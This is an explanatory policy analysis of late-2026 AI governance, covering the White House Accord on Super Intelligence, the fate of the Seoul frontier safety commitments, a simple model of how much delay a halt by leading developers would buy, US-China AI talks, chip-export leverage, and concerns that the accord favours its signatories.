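On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start'*).

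The one-page accord asks for four layers of control, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. A company should monitor what its models can do, especially in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and make sure those models do not unintentionally hack into other systems. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator should assess it independently. Finally, an independent committee of the board should oversee the controls. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the text sets up no common auditor or single testing method, so each of the six companies could be tested differently.

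The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force and sets no penalties. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, which is critical of the accord, says every signatory already had all four layers, but the December promises suggest that some companies had not fully put them in place.

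The signatories include the five American developers that lead in computing capacity and their main chip designer. Microsoft and Amazon sent their leaders to the White House lunch but did not sign, and Apple did not attend, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*. No Chinese, European or South Korean developer signed. The accord sets no limit on the size or speed of training, so full compliance would make the leading developers more careful but not necessarily slower.

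### What became of the Seoul commitments

The earlier Frontier AI Safety Commitments had many more parties. Sixteen companies signed them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The twenty included Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, two Emirati organisations, and three Chinese developers. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level.

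METR's 2025 survey of such frameworks, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists twelve of the twenty companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had only a draft by the deadline. The eight missing companies are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and the three Chinese signatories (Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI).

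All five American leaders therefore published something, while none of the Chinese signatories did. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had never signed. Signatories also promised to stay within their limits, which is harder than publishing them. Each company sets its own limits and can rewrite them, so outsiders have no fixed standard for judging whether it has kept that promise.

### Proposals to slow the frontier

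Neither agreement addressed the pace of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slower development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside developers, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it. AI Central points out that the accord both companies signed two weeks later falls short of what they had publicly demanded.

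VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, went further in November, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

These proposals need very different numbers of parties. Letting evaluators in is useful even if only one company does it. A slowdown needs at least all the leaders, because a leader that slows alone mostly just falls behind. A lasting ban has to include everyone who could break it.

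### What a halt by the leaders would achieve

Suppose every leading developer stops training at the same moment, and the nearest outsider is L months behind. If the outsider continues at its old speed, it matches the halted frontier after L months. But some of its progress may have come from the leaders' papers or from training on their models' answers. If that help made up a share d of its speed and now ends, the outsider needs longer:

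time to match = L / (1 − d)

The same reasoning applies to capabilities that nobody has yet. If the leaders would have reached one X months after the halt, the outsider has L + X months of progress to cover, so the capability first appears later by:

delay = (L + X) / (1 − d) − X

For an independent outsider, d is zero and the delay is L. The table uses a capability that the leaders would have reached in 12 months (X = 12). The first two lags are close to those measured for open-weight models on general and cyber tests, and the third is invented.

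| Outsider's lag | Time to match, independent | Time to match, half dependent | Delay of the new capability, independent | Delay of the new capability, half dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 20 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 26 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 24 months | 60 months |

The answer depends more on d, which nobody knows, than on the measured lag. It also depends on what the leaders stop. If they halt training but keep selling access to their existing models, an outsider can keep learning from those models until it catches up. A halt could even speed the outsider up, since investors, customers and restless engineers would have few other places to go. The 20 months in the table's first row are therefore closer to a best case than to a forecast.

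The formula also implies that adding a developer to the agreement delays a new capability only by the difference between that developer's lag and the next outsider's. If the seven leading Chinese developers were equally far behind the frontier, the first six to join would add almost nothing to the delay, which would grow substantially only when the seventh joined.

An agreement among the leading developers is enough to delay the first appearance of a capability for some time. Four months could be enough to fix known security flaws before a stronger hacking model arrives, but it is very little time to solve a research problem or negotiate a treaty.

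Preventing the spread of a capability that the leaders already have is much harder. If only the leaders halt, followers can still reach it, so every follower has to join the agreement, and the number of followers grows as better algorithms reduce the compute required. Even if every developer of open-weight models signed, people could still run and fine-tune the copies they already have.

### Washington and Beijing

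The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). At the summit, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which differ mainly in that the White House writes "super intelligence" and Beijing writes "AI".

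A channel like this needs only two parties. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the intrusion was not deliberate. But the two governments must agree on what counts as an incident and have someone at each end to answer. Two days before the presidents met again, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert.

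Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Trump, who had resisted regulation, announced the next day that they would set up "joint guardrails". He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

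US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said the two presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA notes that this agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. By late November, the dialogue had produced statements of intent but no announced limit on any developer.

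Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* also reports his view that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If he is right, the talks could become harder as China catches up, while an agreement among American companies alone would gain less and less time.

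### Are two governments enough?

One argument for a two-party agreement is that the United States and China have jurisdiction over the five American leaders and the seven Chinese companies that train large general-purpose models. Two governments can also negotiate faster than twenty, and each has strong means of enforcing an agreement at home, though the United States has so far preferred a voluntary accord.

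By the formula, such an agreement would delay a new capability by the lag of the best developer outside the US and China. Nobody has measured that lag in months, but it is probably longer than China's, because South Korea's best model scored well below China's best in August. An agreement between the two governments might therefore gain considerably more time than one among the six companies.

That time would eventually run out. South Korea already plans a state-backed frontier project, and the United Arab Emirates could pay for one. A halt in the United States and China would make such projects more attractive, and engineers with frontier experience could move to join them. An agreement meant to last years, rather than months, therefore needs these countries too.

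Middle powers can offer more than their own restraint. Britain has Google DeepMind's engineers and a government institute that tests both American and Chinese models. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the country's G20 presidency to reach an international AI pact at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying Politico's reporting, describes the plan as close to a "coalition of the willing", though it would still need American and Chinese approval. Few people know what the pact would contain. If the United States and China refused, the coalition could agree on common tests and reporting, but it could not slow frontier development because it would not include the companies doing it.

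### Reaching developers that have not signed

Countries that supply chips can pressure developers outside an agreement by selling only to buyers who accept its limits, or who at least report large training runs. The United States already attaches political conditions to the chips it lets G42 buy.

Such pressure may require few countries. No country holds the whole chip supply chain, so one indispensable supplier, such as Taiwan with its chip factories, can stop a sale by refusing to supply its part. This works only while the buyer has no alternative supplier, and the country that refuses loses the income. Supplying countries have less reason to accept that loss if they have no say in the agreement.

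Supplying countries currently cooperate for purposes other than restraint. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers critical minerals, energy, compute and chip manufacturing, and its purpose is shared prosperity and economic security.

American controls show both the reach of this method and its drawbacks. On 16 November, the day Trump and Xi met, a US rule took effect that began to close a gap that had let Chinese companies use advanced chips in other countries' data centres. The rule requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. China threatened countermeasures. It could also apply pressure through its mineral exports, because its suspension of a ban on exporting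 gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire that month, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported. A government that restricts another country's access to chips may have to loosen those restrictions to get its help with safety, or accept less help.

Refusing to sell is also slow to take effect, because the buyer keeps the chips it already has. A follower four months behind could catch up before those chips became outdated. The threat is weaker still if the buyer plans to get chips elsewhere. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200 because they are trying to build their own supply, according to TechRadar. Supply conditions are therefore better suited to potential developers that still have to buy a large cluster, and are not a good substitute for getting close followers to sign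 an accord.

### Does a small club protect its members?

AI Central argues that the White House accord mainly serves the companies that signed it. According to the accord's text, its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. If they were codified, the signatories would have written the rules and would already comply, while smaller competitors and developers of open-weight models would have to pay for new teams and audits. Federal Trade Commission Chairman Andrew Ferguson has likewise called the leading developers' safety campaign a strategy for locking out competitors. Codification is a realistic prospect, since Senate Majority Leader John Thune said Congress would eventually have to legislate.

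The concern is most serious for open-weight developers, because the accord asks companies to monitor their models in use. Z.ai can monitor the copies of its models that it runs, but not the copies other people have downloaded. A law that copied this requirement without an exception could in effect ban open weights, even if lawmakers only wanted better monitoring.

Supporters of the accord can reply that terms agreed by a few companies need not bind every developer. Zuckerberg presented the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards, and lawmakers could reserve the expensive duties for the largest companies, as California does with its revenue test. Compliance would also cost little compared with competing at the frontier, where the price of chips keeps out far more newcomers than the cost of an auditor and a board committee would.

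This reply is convincing for companies near the frontier, but less so for a team like the one in Abu Dhabi, which trains large models at a small fraction of the leaders' cost. It also doesn't address who writes the standards. The six companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop them, but other developers that might later have to follow them are not part of those meetings.
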